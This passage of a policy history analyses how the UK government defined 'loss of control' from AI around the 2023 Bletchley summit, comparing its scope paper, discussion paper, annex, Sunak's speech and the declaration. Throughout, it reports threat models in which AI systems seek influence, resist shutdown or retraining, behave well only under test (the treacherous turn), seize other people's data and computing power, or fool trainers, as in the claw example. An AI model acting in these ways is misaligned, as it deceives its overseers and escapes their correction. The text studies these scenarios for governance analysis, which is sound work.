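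Leaving out mass automation also affected the loss of control category. In Critch's production web and in *Gradual Disempowerment*, people lose control because machines take over their work, and the summit could hardly discuss that process properly without discussing automation. The omission suggests that officials were thinking mainly of active loss of control, although their definition is too vague to be sure.

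### From two categories to four roundtables

The UK government published the summit's programme on 16 October, three weeks after the scope paper. The programme now had four roundtables on risk. The one on misuse would cover biosecurity and cybersecurity, and the one on loss of control would discuss whether and how very advanced AI could lead to a loss of human control and oversight, and what tools might monitor or prevent this. This description is clearer than the scope paper's because it specifies that humans would lose control and oversight, and it leaves open whether that would happen.

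A third table would consider unpredictable leaps in what AI can do as developers scale up their models. These leaps matter mostly because someone could misuse a new ability or people could lose control of the system, so they are not a separate kind of harm. The fourth table, on integrating frontier AI into society, widened the agenda beyond misuse and loss of control. Its subjects were election disruption, bias, crime, online safety and global inequality. The government had set aside bias, misinformation and mass automation three weeks earlier. Bias was now back on the agenda, as was misinformation, at least where it affects elections, but mass automation was not, at least by name.

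Birtwhistle thought the government had widened the scope in response to feedback. The timing is consistent with this, because critics had objected within hours of the scope paper's publication, and two of the four official events with outside bodies took place in the week before the programme came out. In its summary of 24 events, the UK government reported that participants broadly agreed with the summit's chosen risks but also raised deepfakes, discrimination and job losses. Other countries may also have pressed for the change. Clifford told MPs that views varied widely on whether bias and unequal economic effects should count as safety issues, and he expected "fierce international debate" about it. The programme gives no reason for the fourth table. The evidence of pressure is good, but it does not show whose pressure mattered most.

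### The objections

Several critics objected to the word "frontier". In July, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute had called it an "undefinable moving-target term" that kept existing models out of regulation. Infosecurity Magazine traced the term to an OpenAI paper published that month. It also quoted the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, which defined frontier models as ones that exceed the most advanced existing models. By that definition no existing model is ever a frontier model, which supports Strait's objection.

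The British definition was better because it included models that match the best of the day, and so covered GPT-4 in 2023. Part of his criticism still applies, since a model can do just as much harm after newer ones overtake it. But any fixed threshold would soon go out of date. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, the idea was useful enough to catch on anyway, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) still uses a boundary that moves with the technology.

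Others wanted different subjects on the agenda. Jack Stilgoe of University College London suggested electoral misinformation, deepfake abuse, labour rights, privacy and the rights of creators. On 30 October, more than 100 organisations and experts signed an open letter calling the summit "a missed opportunity". Connected by Data, which campaigns for a public say over data, the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and the digital rights campaigners Open Rights Group jointly coordinated the letter. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists Amnesty International, Mozilla and several international union confederations among the signatories. The AI Now Institute also signed, although it had a place at the summit.

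The signatories objected to the guest list and the agenda. They called the summit a "closed door event" that focused on remote existential risks from systems built by the companies that wanted to shape the rules. They were concerned about harms that were already happening, such as algorithms firing workers, lenders judging people by their postcode, and police using discredited predictive methods.

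The full letter, which the TUC published, does not use the phrase "loss of control" or mention the new roundtable on society. It criticises the focus on existential risk, a term the government had not used in the scope paper. But this was a fair guess at what the government meant, because four days earlier Sunak had warned in a speech that humanity could lose control of AI completely. The signatories argued that dealing with present harms would lay the foundations for managing later ones.

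Abby Burke of Open Rights Group challenged the government's reason for limiting the summit's scope. She said that British public bodies were already using automated decisions in ways that exposed people to error and bias on a massive scale. If so, the domestic policies that were supposed to cover these harms were failing.

Some outsiders defended the narrow scope. Alina Patelli, a computer scientist at Aston University, called it appropriate in comments to the Science Media Centre. Gill (2023) argued in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble* that governments should prepare for unlikely but severe risks, as Covid had shown, but doubted that Britain could lead the world before it had worked out its own rules. Sunak reasoned similarly. Computer Weekly reported him saying that nobody needed to lose sleep over existential risks "right now", but that the consequences would be incredibly serious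 if they came about. This is a good reason to discuss such risks somewhere, but whether they should have taken up half of the original agenda is harder to say.

### The government's reply

Clifford and Emran Mian, a senior official at DSIT, appeared before the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee a week after the summit. Clifford agreed that unacceptable bias was a safety risk. He rejected the division between long-term and short-term risks because he expected companies to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much as GPT-4. This argument is strongest for misuse, since a more capable model could help an attacker on the day it comes out. Most of the loss-of-control scenarios described by then would take longer.

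Mian said that the split between civil society groups worried about the present and technical organisations worried about extinction had been "massively oversold". The best evidence for this was a roundtable demonstration in which a model gave less ambitious advice when cues suggested that the user was working class. The summit did discuss present harms, but Clifford acknowledged that it had focused particularly on catastrophic risk, which was roughly its critics' complaint.

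The later scientific reports did not keep the two categories. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, which come from widespread use of AI across society and the economy.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Some of the critics assumed that focusing on existential risk draws attention away from present harms. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* had urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI posed risks today. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this assumption on members of the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

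They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. In each, one group read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks from AI, a second group read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were, and how much they would matter.

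The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected people's views of immediate harms. The p-value in brackets, adjusted because the experiments tested many hypotheses, is roughly the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines did nothing.

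| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | -0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |

If the existential headlines had distracted people, these numbers would be negative. Only one is negative, and the result did not recur in the larger third study. That number comes from the only study with British participants, but the published figure combines them with the Americans, so it does not show that Britons reacted differently. In the third study, participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

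This is fairly good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people care less about discrimination or lost jobs. It is less relevant to the summit, because people can worry about two things at once, but the organisers had to choose what to cover and whom to invite with about 100 places and two days. The signatories of the open letter were complaining about those choices. The experiments also measured opinions just after a single reading, so months of coverage or a prime minister's speeches could have a different effect.

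Existential risk may also be a poor way to win public support. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group. Children and jobs were the themes with the most potential to mobilise people. The scope paper had left jobs, which it called "mass automation", to other forums.

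## What the government's discussion paper meant by loss of control

The scope paper mentioned loss of control without explaining how people might lose it. The government gave an explanation in its discussion paper, published on 25 October, a week before the summit. The original version, *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (UK government, 2023), is 45 pages long. About three of those pages cover loss of control, following sections on misuse and on societal harms such as bias and lost jobs.

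The UK government named two factors that could contribute to loss of control, which match its passive and active forms. People may find it increasingly difficult to take back decisions they have handed over, and AI systems may "actively seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". The draft communiqué of 16 October contained a version of the quoted phrase.

### Handing over decisions

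The government began its discussion of the first factor with systems that organisations already use. Besides recommendation algorithms, it mentioned medical algorithms that had misdiagnosed American patients or recommended the wrong prescriptions. It called these systems misaligned and observed that people keep handing control to them anyway, often because they work at least as well as human judgement or cost less.

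The government expected the pressure to hand control to AI to grow as the systems improve and companies compete. People also trust these systems too much. In a survey by the consultancy Deloitte, 43% of people who used generative AI wrongly believed that its answers were always factually correct, and 38% believed it was unbiased. Once the economy depends on AI, putting people back in charge becomes expensive, and it may also be risky if the systems have changed things in ways nobody understands. The government gave finance as an example. By then, AI could be steering society against its long-term interests, even though no developer intended it. The government compared this to climate change, which many people recognise but find difficult to stop.

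The medical examples are weaker evidence of loss of control than they seem. The footnotes cite magazine articles about IBM's Watson, which "overpromised and underdelivered" according to the headline, and about an algorithm that affected whether patients got opioid painkillers. These are mostly cases of products that worked badly, and they count as misalignment only because the paper's definition of alignment covers a system's behaviour as well as its goals. They are good evidence that organisations adopt faulty systems, but a hospital that is disappointed with Watson keeps control because it can cancel the contract.

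For this to be a loss of control, people must be unable to go back. The government relied here on Christiano's *What failure looks like* and Critch's post about the production web. It treated both as describing the same process, although Critch thought people could lose control to machines that did what their owners asked. The heading above the passage mentions only "misaligned AI systems", so the government used Critch's story without his point that alignment might not be enough.

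### Systems that seek influence

The government thought an AI system could actively reduce human control only if it had both the disposition to do so and enough capability to succeed when people took countermeasures. For example, if a shopkeeper's program would do anything to avoid being replaced but could only fill in order forms, he could simply unplug it. If it could break into his bank but had no reason to, he would be safe until somebody gave it one.

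The government's first explanation of the disposition was that a bad actor might give it to a system, for instance by telling the system to preserve itself. The government had in mind terrorists and people who regard advanced AI as humanity's natural successor. Such people might also remove safeguards. Because some safeguards limit what a system can do, a system without them could be more capable than any that a responsible developer was using.

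Bostrom and Carlsmith were mainly concerned with machines that seek power although nobody wants them to. Including bad actors widens the loss-of-control category and makes it overlap with misuse, which the scope paper had defined as harm by a bad actor with help from AI. A terrorist who instructs a system to escape human control, for example, belongs in both categories.

The second explanation is unintended goals. The argument has four steps:

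1. Nobody knows how to make sure that AI systems do not pursue unintended goals, and this is especially difficult for very advanced systems.
2. Researchers have seen many examples in the laboratory. In one, people trained an AI system to grasp a ball by giving it feedback on its attempts. It learned to put its claw between the ball and the camera, so that it only looked as if it had grasped the ball.
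3. Many possible unintended goals would be easier to achieve if people had less control.
4. Future systems may consistently do what advances their goals, so a system with such a goal might try to reduce human control without anyone telling it to.

The first two steps had good support in 2023. The third summarizes Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. The fourth needs the word "may" because, as Carlsmith had pointed out, a system can have a faulty objective without ever considering a plan to gain power. The claw, for example, fooled its trainers but did not try to stop them from retraining it.

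### What the systems of 2023 could do

The government named three capabilities that a system could use to reduce human control, and most of its evidence concerned manipulation. A companion chatbot based on GPT-3 quickly won the trust of its users, one of whom was "happily retired from human relationships". Language models tended to agree with their users' views, and larger models did so more. Models could also maintain a lie in a simple deception game. In an online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from a model that favoured one opinion, and afterwards they agreed with that opinion considerably more often.

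This evidence shows that people are easy to sway, which was already known. According to a footnote, nearly 70,000 people reported romance scams to the American authorities in 2022, with losses of more than $1 billion. The evidence doesn't show a system trying to gain influence for itself, but it is still relevant because a system with that disposition could do what the scammers do.

The second capability is cyber offence, which a system could use to get money, computing power and access to critical infrastructure. The third is autonomous replication and adaptation, which ARC Evals tested for. The government said no system could do this yet, but cited results in which AI agents managed some of the relevant tasks. In the same tests, the agents, which ran on GPT-4 and Claude, were unreliable at listing the top ten BBC news stories and failed to work out whom a company had recently hired.

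The government concluded that these capabilities were not yet enough to pose significant risks. It added that loss of control could be catastrophic only if AI systems gained or were given some control over systems such as military or financial ones.

### The sources in the footnotes

The footnotes to these pages are the strongest documentary link between the British government and the arguments from Oxford and Berkeley. The government's earlier texts gave no sources for their claims about such risks. The discussion paper cited Bostrom, Carlsmith, Christiano, Critch and Russell, as well as Richard Ngo's *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, about how modern training methods might produce misaligned systems. It also cited a sceptical article in *Scientific American* by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna.

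| Claim in the discussion paper | Source in the footnotes |
|---|---|
| AI systems could steer society against its long-term interests without any developer intending it | Christiano's and Critch's posts |
| Many possible unintended goals would be easier to achieve with less human control | Chapter 7 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* |
| Future systems may consistently act to advance their goals | Ngo's paper and Carlsmith's report |
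| Some researchers think AI systems will actively reduce human control by default if development continues as it is | A Berkeley news article about Russell |
| Other researchers doubt that anyone can assess how plausible such scenarios are | Bender and Hanna's article |

Whoever chose these sources knew the literature well enough to match each claim with the right work. Chapter 7 of Bostrom's book, for example, explains why machines with different goals would seek the same means. Some of the references are oddly casual, though. The link for Bostrom's chapter goes to the book's Wikipedia page, and the two posts appear without their authors' names, so few readers would realise that Christiano, one of the paper's reviewers, wrote one of them.

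The citations also came a month after the government chose the category. They show how officials justified it in October and make it likely that some officials knew these works earlier, but they can't show that the works led to the decision.

### What the government changed

The biggest change is that the argument no longer includes superintelligence. The word appears only in the titles of works the government cited. The government instead described general-purpose agents that might surpass human experts in fields such as political strategy, weapons design or self-improvement. Carlsmith's argument did not need superintelligence either.

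The change makes the argument easier to accept, because readers need not believe in a machine that is better than people at nearly everything. It also removes Bostrom's explanation of why people would lose control, which is that a superintelligent machine would outwit its makers whatever they tried. In the government's account, a system needs enough ability to overcome countermeasures, and it's an open question whether any system will have it.

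The phrase "existential risk" has also disappeared, except from the title of Carlsmith's report. The government wrote that loss of control could be "permanent and catastrophic", which has a similar meaning. But in the introduction it called a loss of trust in AI the "overarching risk", because this would permanently deny future generations the benefits of the technology. Bostrom had also worried about permanently losing a better future, but he thought AI itself might cause the loss.

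The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, kept more of the original literature in an annex, the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023). It discusses existential risk by name, although it defines it as human extinction or societal collapse. That is looser than Bostrom's definition, since a society can collapse and recover. It describes three ways in which AI might cause a catastrophe:

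- **Misalignment.** A system that can improve itself and act without human oversight pursues its goals in a way that harms people, and they cannot correct it or switch it off.
- **A single point of failure.** One company gets so far ahead that its model runs many vital systems, and they fail in unexpected ways.
- **Overreliance.** People come to depend irreversibly on systems they don't fully understand.

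The second route does not appear in the main paper's loss of control pages, and it requires neither a system that seeks influence nor a society that gradually gives up control. The annex also uses the category differently. In its list of likely future risks, loss of control means that an autonomous model escapes human oversight and does harm. Overreliance is a separate item in that list, but the main paper counts it as half of loss of control.

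Bostrom's treacherous turn appears in the annex but not in the main paper's account of loss of control. There, the office described five scenarios for 2030, which it stressed were not predictions. In one, a company releases a system that seems to be AGI, and its testers cannot tell whether it is hiding things because it has recognised the test. Some researchers fear that the system could set off the uncontrolled development of a superintelligence. In another, AI agents take over other people's data and computing power to finish their tasks, much as Omohundro and Bostrom would have expected.

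The annex also includes some of the proposed remedies, among them tripwires, which are one of Bostrom's methods, and ways of preventing a model from evading a shutdown. The footnotes for shutdown were evidently meant to cite first a paper co-written by Armstrong and then *The Off-Switch Game*, but the numbering is off by one, so the second leads to a study of how GPT-4 corrects translations.

### Whether the caveats were fair

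The government described the subject as disputed seven times in about three pages. It called the fear that AI systems will seek influence "contested" and the threat model "controversial", and ended with "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". *UK government publishes frontier AI capabilities and risks*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, remarked on how often such warnings accompanied catastrophic risk.

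Experts disagreed about whether loss of control was a real possibility. The government cited Hinton, Bengio and the extinction statement, which over 100 AI professors had signed, in support of the view that it was. The Government Office for Science consulted more than 50 experts, whose estimates of when AGI would appear ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. The office acknowledged that these experts were not a representative sample.

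It is harder to tell how expert opinion was divided. The government wrote that many experts thought loss of control very unlikely, but its only source for this was Bender and Hanna's article, which it cited again for doubts about whether anyone can assess such scenarios. The article's headline is a call to focus on AI's real harms instead of "end-of-humanity hype", which is an argument about priorities, and one article by two critics cannot show what many experts believed. The government explained in the introduction that the paper concentrates on evidence for risks, so the imbalance was partly deliberate.

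The government cited three surveys of machine learning researchers, but only to discuss when machines would reach human ability. It acknowledged that critics had questioned the most recent survey, partly because its 734 replies came from just 17% of those asked.

The two camps may also have been closer than the wording suggests. The annex reproduces the scale that British intelligence analysts use to put probabilities into words. On this scale, anything up to 5% is a "remote chance", which covers Carlsmith's first estimate of about 5%, and 10% to 20% is "highly unlikely", which covers Toby Ord's one in ten. According to the annex, many experts regarded an existential threat as "highly unlikely". If the officials were using this scale, which is not certain, Ord could have agreed with those experts and still been very worried.

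The paper's caveats were accurate but not very informative. They showed that experts disagreed, but didn't distinguish those who thought such systems were impossible from those who thought the danger was unlikely or the discussion was a distraction.

The caveats may have come from the reviewers, or officials may simply have written cautiously. Christiano and Bengio sat on the review panel beside people who were sceptical of claims about AI catastrophe, such as Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, and Sara Hooker, who led a research laboratory at the AI company Cohere. But the government did not publish the panel's comments, and the annex has similar caveats although the panel was not responsible for it.

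### Sunak's speech

Sunak described the risk more dramatically the next day in a speech at the Royal Society in London, *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023). He called the new reports "a stark warning" and listed weapons, terrorism and crime among the dangers. He also warned of losing control completely to a superintelligence, though only in "the most unlikely but extreme cases", and then quoted the extinction statement.

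He told people not to lose sleep over it, and said that he did not want to be alarmist and that some experts thought it would never happen. He was more cautious than the discussion paper in calling the outcome most unlikely, since the paper called its likelihood controversial. But he brought back superintelligence and extinction, which officials had kept out of the main argument. The closest match to his description in the reports is the annex's imaginary AGI of 2030.

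The official press release, the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously…* (2023), gave yet another definition. Within two days the government had described loss of control in four ways:

| Text | How people lose control | Superintelligence | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion paper | They hand over decisions, or AI systems seek influence | Only in the titles of sources | Controversial |
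| Annex | An autonomous model escapes oversight and does harm | In one of five scenarios | Many experts consider an existential threat highly unlikely |
| Press release | AI systems act autonomously against our intentions or values | Not mentioned | Not stated |
| Sunak's speech | Through "super intelligence" | Central | Most unlikely |

Only the discussion paper counts the gradual handover of decisions to AI as loss of control. The narrower meaning used elsewhere suits the remedy Sunak announced, the AI Safety Institute, because testers can look for dangerous abilities in a model more easily than they can detect an economy's growing dependence on it.

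The disclaimers did little to improve the speech's reception. Heale thought "Dr Doom" would have been a fitting nickname for Sunak at certain points. Experts quoted in Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* repeated the complaint that present harms were getting too little attention. On 30 October, The Irish Times (2023) published an article in which Sunak repeated the warning almost word for word. This time he attributed it to "some experts" and again advised against alarm.

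Sunak argued that leaders had a responsibility to act when so many of the biggest developers warned of such risks. The Government Office for Science was warier of the companies. In the UK government's annex, it pointed out that AI firms need to attract investment by making their models seem powerful, and judged it highly likely that this influenced what industry figures said in public and in private. It was discussing predictions of AGI. A warning of extinction seems less likely to attract investors, but it also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Sunak's argument would have been stronger if he had relied on the professors who signed the extinction statement, most of whom had less to gain.

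## How the wording was softened in the Bletchley Declaration

Six days after Sunak warned that humanity could lose control of AI completely, 28 countries and the EU published a declaration that never uses the phrase "loss of control" or the words "superintelligence", "extinction" or "existential". The governments agreed instead that frontier AI might bring "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

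Britain had first proposed blunter wording. Its draft communiqué of 16 October, which Milligan and Deutsch quoted for Bloomberg, warned that AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, printed the same sentence but took it from Bloomberg, so the draft's wording is known only from a single leak. The leak is very probably genuine, because the government published almost the same words in its discussion paper nine days after the date on the draft.

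### The two texts compared

Milligan and Deutsch quoted only parts of the draft, so a passage in the declaration may look new only because they left out its equivalent. The table includes only passages that exist in both versions and quotes the final text as the UK government published it.

| Subject | Draft, 16 October | Declaration, 1 November |
|---|---|---|
| The control problem | "AI systems may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
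| Rank of misuse and control | "The most significant of these risks arise from" them | "Substantial risks may arise from" them |
| Worst outcome | "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Where that harm comes from | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| Narrow systems that matter | Those with "dangerous capabilities" | Those with "capabilities that cause harm" |
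| Developers with a special responsibility | Those whose work is "potentially dangerous" | Those whose systems are "potentially harmful" |
| How people make and use AI | It "must" be safe and responsible | It "should" be safe and responsible |
| Measures for testing | "clear evaluation metrics" | "appropriate evaluation metrics" |
| Why these issues arise | Capabilities are "not fully understood" | They are "not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict" |

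Some edits did not weaken the text. "Serious" is at least as strong as "significant", and the point about prediction gives readers another reason to worry. The declaration also kept the word "catastrophic" and the idea that a catastrophe could be unintentional. A few edits may be only stylistic, since the draft used "significant" for both the harm and the risks.

All four uses of "dangerous" that Milligan and Deutsch quoted were changed, and the word appears nowhere in the declaration, so its removal looks deliberate. "Must" was not removed entirely, as the governments still accepted that "safety must be considered across the AI lifecycle".

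### What the changes do to the claim

In the draft, AI systems are the subject of the verb "seek", so even a reader who had never heard of Bostrom could tell who might take control and from whom. The declaration refers to "issues" arising and does not mention anyone taking control.

Suppose a shopkeeper's accountant tells him that his ordering program may be trying to make itself impossible to replace. He would disconnect it from the network before investigating, and he would not rely on the program's own reports. If the accountant instead mentions an unintended issue of control relating to the shopkeeper's intentions, he will probably ask the software company for an update. The second description is also true of the first situation, but it applies equally to a program that keeps ordering cheddar when he wants brie.

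The declaration's phrase therefore includes the draft's scenario without describing it, and the description was what made the scenario alarming. Engineers can find a design fault by testing, fix it and test again. But a system that seeks influence may behave well during the test, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, or resist the repair. The declaration calls for developers of the most powerful systems to carry out safety testing and evaluations, which are a good answer to design faults but a less complete one to a system that seeks influence.

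The new phrase is also broader than the draft's sentence, which describes only active loss of control. The declaration's phrase could cover passive loss of control too, but only if the systems are misaligned, so it would still not cover Critch's production web.

By calling issues of control "unintended", the declaration removes the discussion paper's overlap between misuse and loss of control. Under its wording, a terrorist who tells a system to escape human control fits only under "intentional misuse".

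The declaration also dropped values from the idea of alignment. In September the UK government had written of systems aligned with "our values and intentions", but the declaration refers only to "human intent". Twenty-eight governments would have found it hard to say whose values "ours" were. But a system can do what its user intends and still do something that nearly everyone else thinks is wrong. The declaration doesn't settle whose intent counts, either. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directed a Cambridge research programme on the future of AI, welcomed the agreement in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023) but warned that "key aspects of AI alignment remain under-defined". He was writing about how to test models, but his warning applies at least as well to the declaration's explanation of the control problem in terms of alignment.

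The declaration also dropped the draft's ranking of risks. The draft listed misuse and problems of control as the most significant risks at the frontier, which matched the two categories in the scope paper. The declaration described them as substantial risks that "may" arise. A separate paragraph covered human rights, fairness, bias, privacy and deceptive content, all of which the governments called "critically important". They also named disinformation as a risk that frontier systems could amplify. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, where misuse by a criminal or a terrorist is easy to imagine. Neither the declaration nor the scope paper gave an example of the control problem.

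### What Britain had left out already

Britain itself, not only foreign governments, softened the wording. Despite the extinction statement that spring, the scope paper mentioned neither extinction nor superintelligence. Neither appears in the parts of the draft that became public.

British officials may have dropped even the word "loss" before the negotiation was properly under way. The draft has "issues of control", and the final text kept that phrase. Unless "loss of control" appeared in a part of the draft that was not quoted, officials had replaced it by 16 October. They may have sounded out other governments first and written what they expected those governments to accept. Three days later, Milligan and Deutsch's source said that Sunak's administration was close to a final version, which suggests that the draft was not an opening position.

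The declaration is also closer to the scope paper than the draft was. Both the scope paper and the declaration tie the control problem to alignment, and neither describes an AI system as trying to do anything. Whoever removed the clause about influence could replace it with wording that Britain had chosen in September, when it did not need anyone else's agreement.

### Whether more signatures meant weaker words

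A simple explanation for the softening is that wording weakens as more governments have to agree to it. This can be tested by comparing five British or British-led texts.

| Text | Who had to agree | How it describes the control problem | Its standing among the risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope paper, 25 September | Britain | "Loss of control" risks from systems people would want to be aligned | One of two categories |
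| Draft communiqué, 16 October | Britain, before circulating it | "Issues of control", where AI systems seek influence | Among the most significant at the frontier |
| Discussion paper, 25 October | Britain | "Loss of control", through handing over decisions or through systems that actively seek influence | "Hypothetical and hotly disputed" |
| Declaration, 1 November | 28 countries and the EU | "Issues of control" relating to alignment | Substantial |
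| Chair's Summary, 2 November | Britain | "Loss of control", with no explanation | One of three "particularly pressing" concerns |

The last two rows are the best evidence for the explanation because they are only a day apart. In the Chair's Summary, the UK government reported that participants had recognised misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability as particularly pressing. It also placed loss of control among "the most extreme risks of all" when describing the work of the new AI Safety Institute. Many of these participants represented governments that had just accepted a declaration without the phrase "loss of control".

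Stronger wording also returned in the Chair's Summary, which needed no signatures. It records a suggestion that models "must be proven to be safe" before release, and that governments should otherwise presume them dangerous. Participants also discussed whether AI in critical infrastructure should have "an infallible off-switch". That proposal assumes that developers can build a machine that won't interfere with its off-switch, which the Berkeley researchers had found difficult. The suggestions were not binding, and the summary does not say who made them. The UK Government's roundtable summaries, which also needed no signatures, cover a roundtable devoted to loss of control and contain many sentences that begin "We should" or "We must".

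The discussion paper also suggests this. The government published it, with a stronger version of the influence clause, on 25 October, the day by which officials hoped to settle the declaration. British officials evidently still thought the idea was worth mentioning, so the clause's disappearance from the declaration is easier to understand if somebody else objected, or if Britain expected somebody to.

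The need for foreign consent doesn't fully explain the softened wording. Britain didn't need it for the scope paper or the Chair's Summary, yet neither explains how people might lose control. The Declaration, which 28 governments signed, uses the strong word "catastrophic". According to *On the UK Summit*, a LessWrong post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the Chair's Summary mentions neither existential nor catastrophic risk. If he is right, Britain on its own described the harm in milder terms than it had persuaded China and Brazil to accept the day before.

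It would be fairer to say that the declaration lost its explanation of how people might lose control, and its claim about which risks matter most, so that countries could agree on it. The number of signatories had little to do with how strong the adjectives were.

### What is known of the negotiation

Officials hoped to settle the text by 25 October, but it is unclear whether they did. If so, Sunak already knew when he spoke about superintelligence on 26 October that the declaration would contain no similar statement.

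Milligan and Deutsch also reported that the European Commission was pressing for a way to collaborate internationally on frontier AI safety that would fit the EU's own legislation. The Commission hoped the subjects covered would include the misuse of AI in cyber-attacks and what the article calls "the ability for advanced systems to lose control". The phrase is odd, since one would expect people to lose control, not the systems, but the Commission evidently wanted the text to address control. The final version refers twice to "applicable legal frameworks". This would suit the Commission, since the EU had its own law on the way, but the words could have been in the draft from the start.

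China's presence was the most surprising thing about the summit, which makes it the obvious possible reason for the softer wording. Clifford came close to saying so a week later, when he told MPs about the well-known differences between China and the West and added that "we obviously had to keep the declaration relatively high-level", according to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's transcript. In ChinaTalk's 2024 interview, *Matt Clifford*, he recalled that the British had expected from the start that any truly global agreement would be "thin", with a thicker one among Western countries.

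Clifford's account of Beijing, however, does not suggest resistance to the idea of losing control. He found it much more like "pushing on an open door" than anyone expected. The Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute, included autonomous replication in its presentation on risk, and Clifford was struck by how closely its list of dangers matched what he would have read on an effective altruist forum. South China Morning Post (2023) reported that Wu Zhaohui, the Chinese vice-minister at Bletchley, offered more collaboration on an international framework.

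Some Chinese scientists wanted to go much further than their government had agreed to. *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer* (Meyer, 2023) cites a *Financial Times* report that several Chinese academics at the summit had signed a statement calling for stricter measures against AI's "existential risk to humanity". Meyer notes that this was not China's official position. The official position later shifted, and by October 2024 Premier Li Qiang and the foreign minister, Wang Yi, had both called for measures to prevent a loss of human control, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024).

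Academics do not negotiate for their government, and a premier's later remarks do not establish what his diplomats wanted in October 2023. China may therefore have objected to the clause about influence. But everything on record about Chinese views of the subject mildly suggests that it did not, so attributing this edit to China is speculation.

Australia's government also had doubters. On the Effective Altruism Forum, commenters on *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* were relieved that Australia had signed at all. Ed Husic, the minister who represented it, had dismissed concerns about catastrophic risk in a newspaper article that June. One commenter recalled that at a public meeting in August, a senior adviser to Husic's department had compared regulating advanced AI to the Wright brothers planning rules for a colony on Mars. Another observed that one or two countries can easily spoil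 a consensus. The commenters had campaigned for Australia to take the risk seriously and hoped they had made a difference, so they had some reason to make the outcome sound uncertain. But their examples are specific, and they show that a friendly government could have objected to a sentence about machines seeking influence.

The committee's chair asked Clifford which parts of the communiqué or the roundtables had been hardest to agree. He declined to discuss the negotiations but offered three themes on which big questions remained: whether companies should release powerful models openly, how broadly to define safety, and how to treat countries that use AI but do not build it. Control was not among them, but this is only weak evidence that nobody argued about it, since he had just said he would leave out the details.

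His second theme probably explains why the drafters removed the ranking of risks. If some governments thought that bias and unequal economic effects were safety issues, a sentence naming misuse and control as the most significant risks would have been awkward for them, even though it concerned only frontier AI. The Chair's Summary confirms that participants had "a range of views as to which risks should be prioritised". Clifford also told MPs that the meaning of frontier AI had been contentious, which may explain why the declaration defines the term at such length.

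There is no comparable clue to why the clause about influence was removed, and neither of Clifford's accounts explains it. A government may have thought the idea too speculative, or a diplomat may have disliked attributing aims to software. British officials may also have returned to their usual description of the problem. When Clifford explained to MPs what he meant by safety, his second element was whether a system's actions "align with the intentions of the user", which is very close to the declaration's phrase.

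Concessions were likely in any case, because a government mainly concerned with attendance and getting AI safety onto the international agenda will usually give up a clause to gain a signatory. Two weeks before the summit, Downing Street was playing down reports that the German chancellor would stay away, and the EU had not decided whether its commissioner would travel. Clifford said that in the summer he and his colleagues would probably have been content just to put AI safety on the international agenda.

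### Whether the softening mattered

Mowshowitz complained that the summit had softened the language "around issues that matter most" and that the declaration neglected existential risk. He was still pleased, writing that "Catastrophic is not as good as existential or extinction but will have to do" and that he would have been thrilled six months earlier to hear that governments would get so far. Control AI, a campaign group, criticised both the declaration and Sunak's closing speech for leaving out extinction, which the prime minister had mentioned before. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum gave the wording "maybe B+", noting that it "stops short" of even alluding to a takeover by AI.

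Others welcomed the lack of emphasis on existential risk. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Bletchley Declaration*, Aldo Faisal, an AI professor at Imperial College London, called the declaration sensible and praised a shift away from "science fiction inspired existential risks". Rashik Parmar, the head of BCS, the professional body for computing, was pleased with the attention to disinformation, which he considered more pressing than speculation about existential risk.

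The discussion paper gives Faisal's view some support. A government that calls a risk "hotly disputed" in one document can hardly ask 28 countries to call it one of the most significant in another. Removing the ranking made the declaration a more accurate account of what governments and experts agreed on. This defence works less well for the clause about influence, because the draft said only that AI systems "may" seek to reduce human control. A signatory who doubted this could have kept the "may", but the edit removed the description of what might happen and left the uncertainty unchanged.

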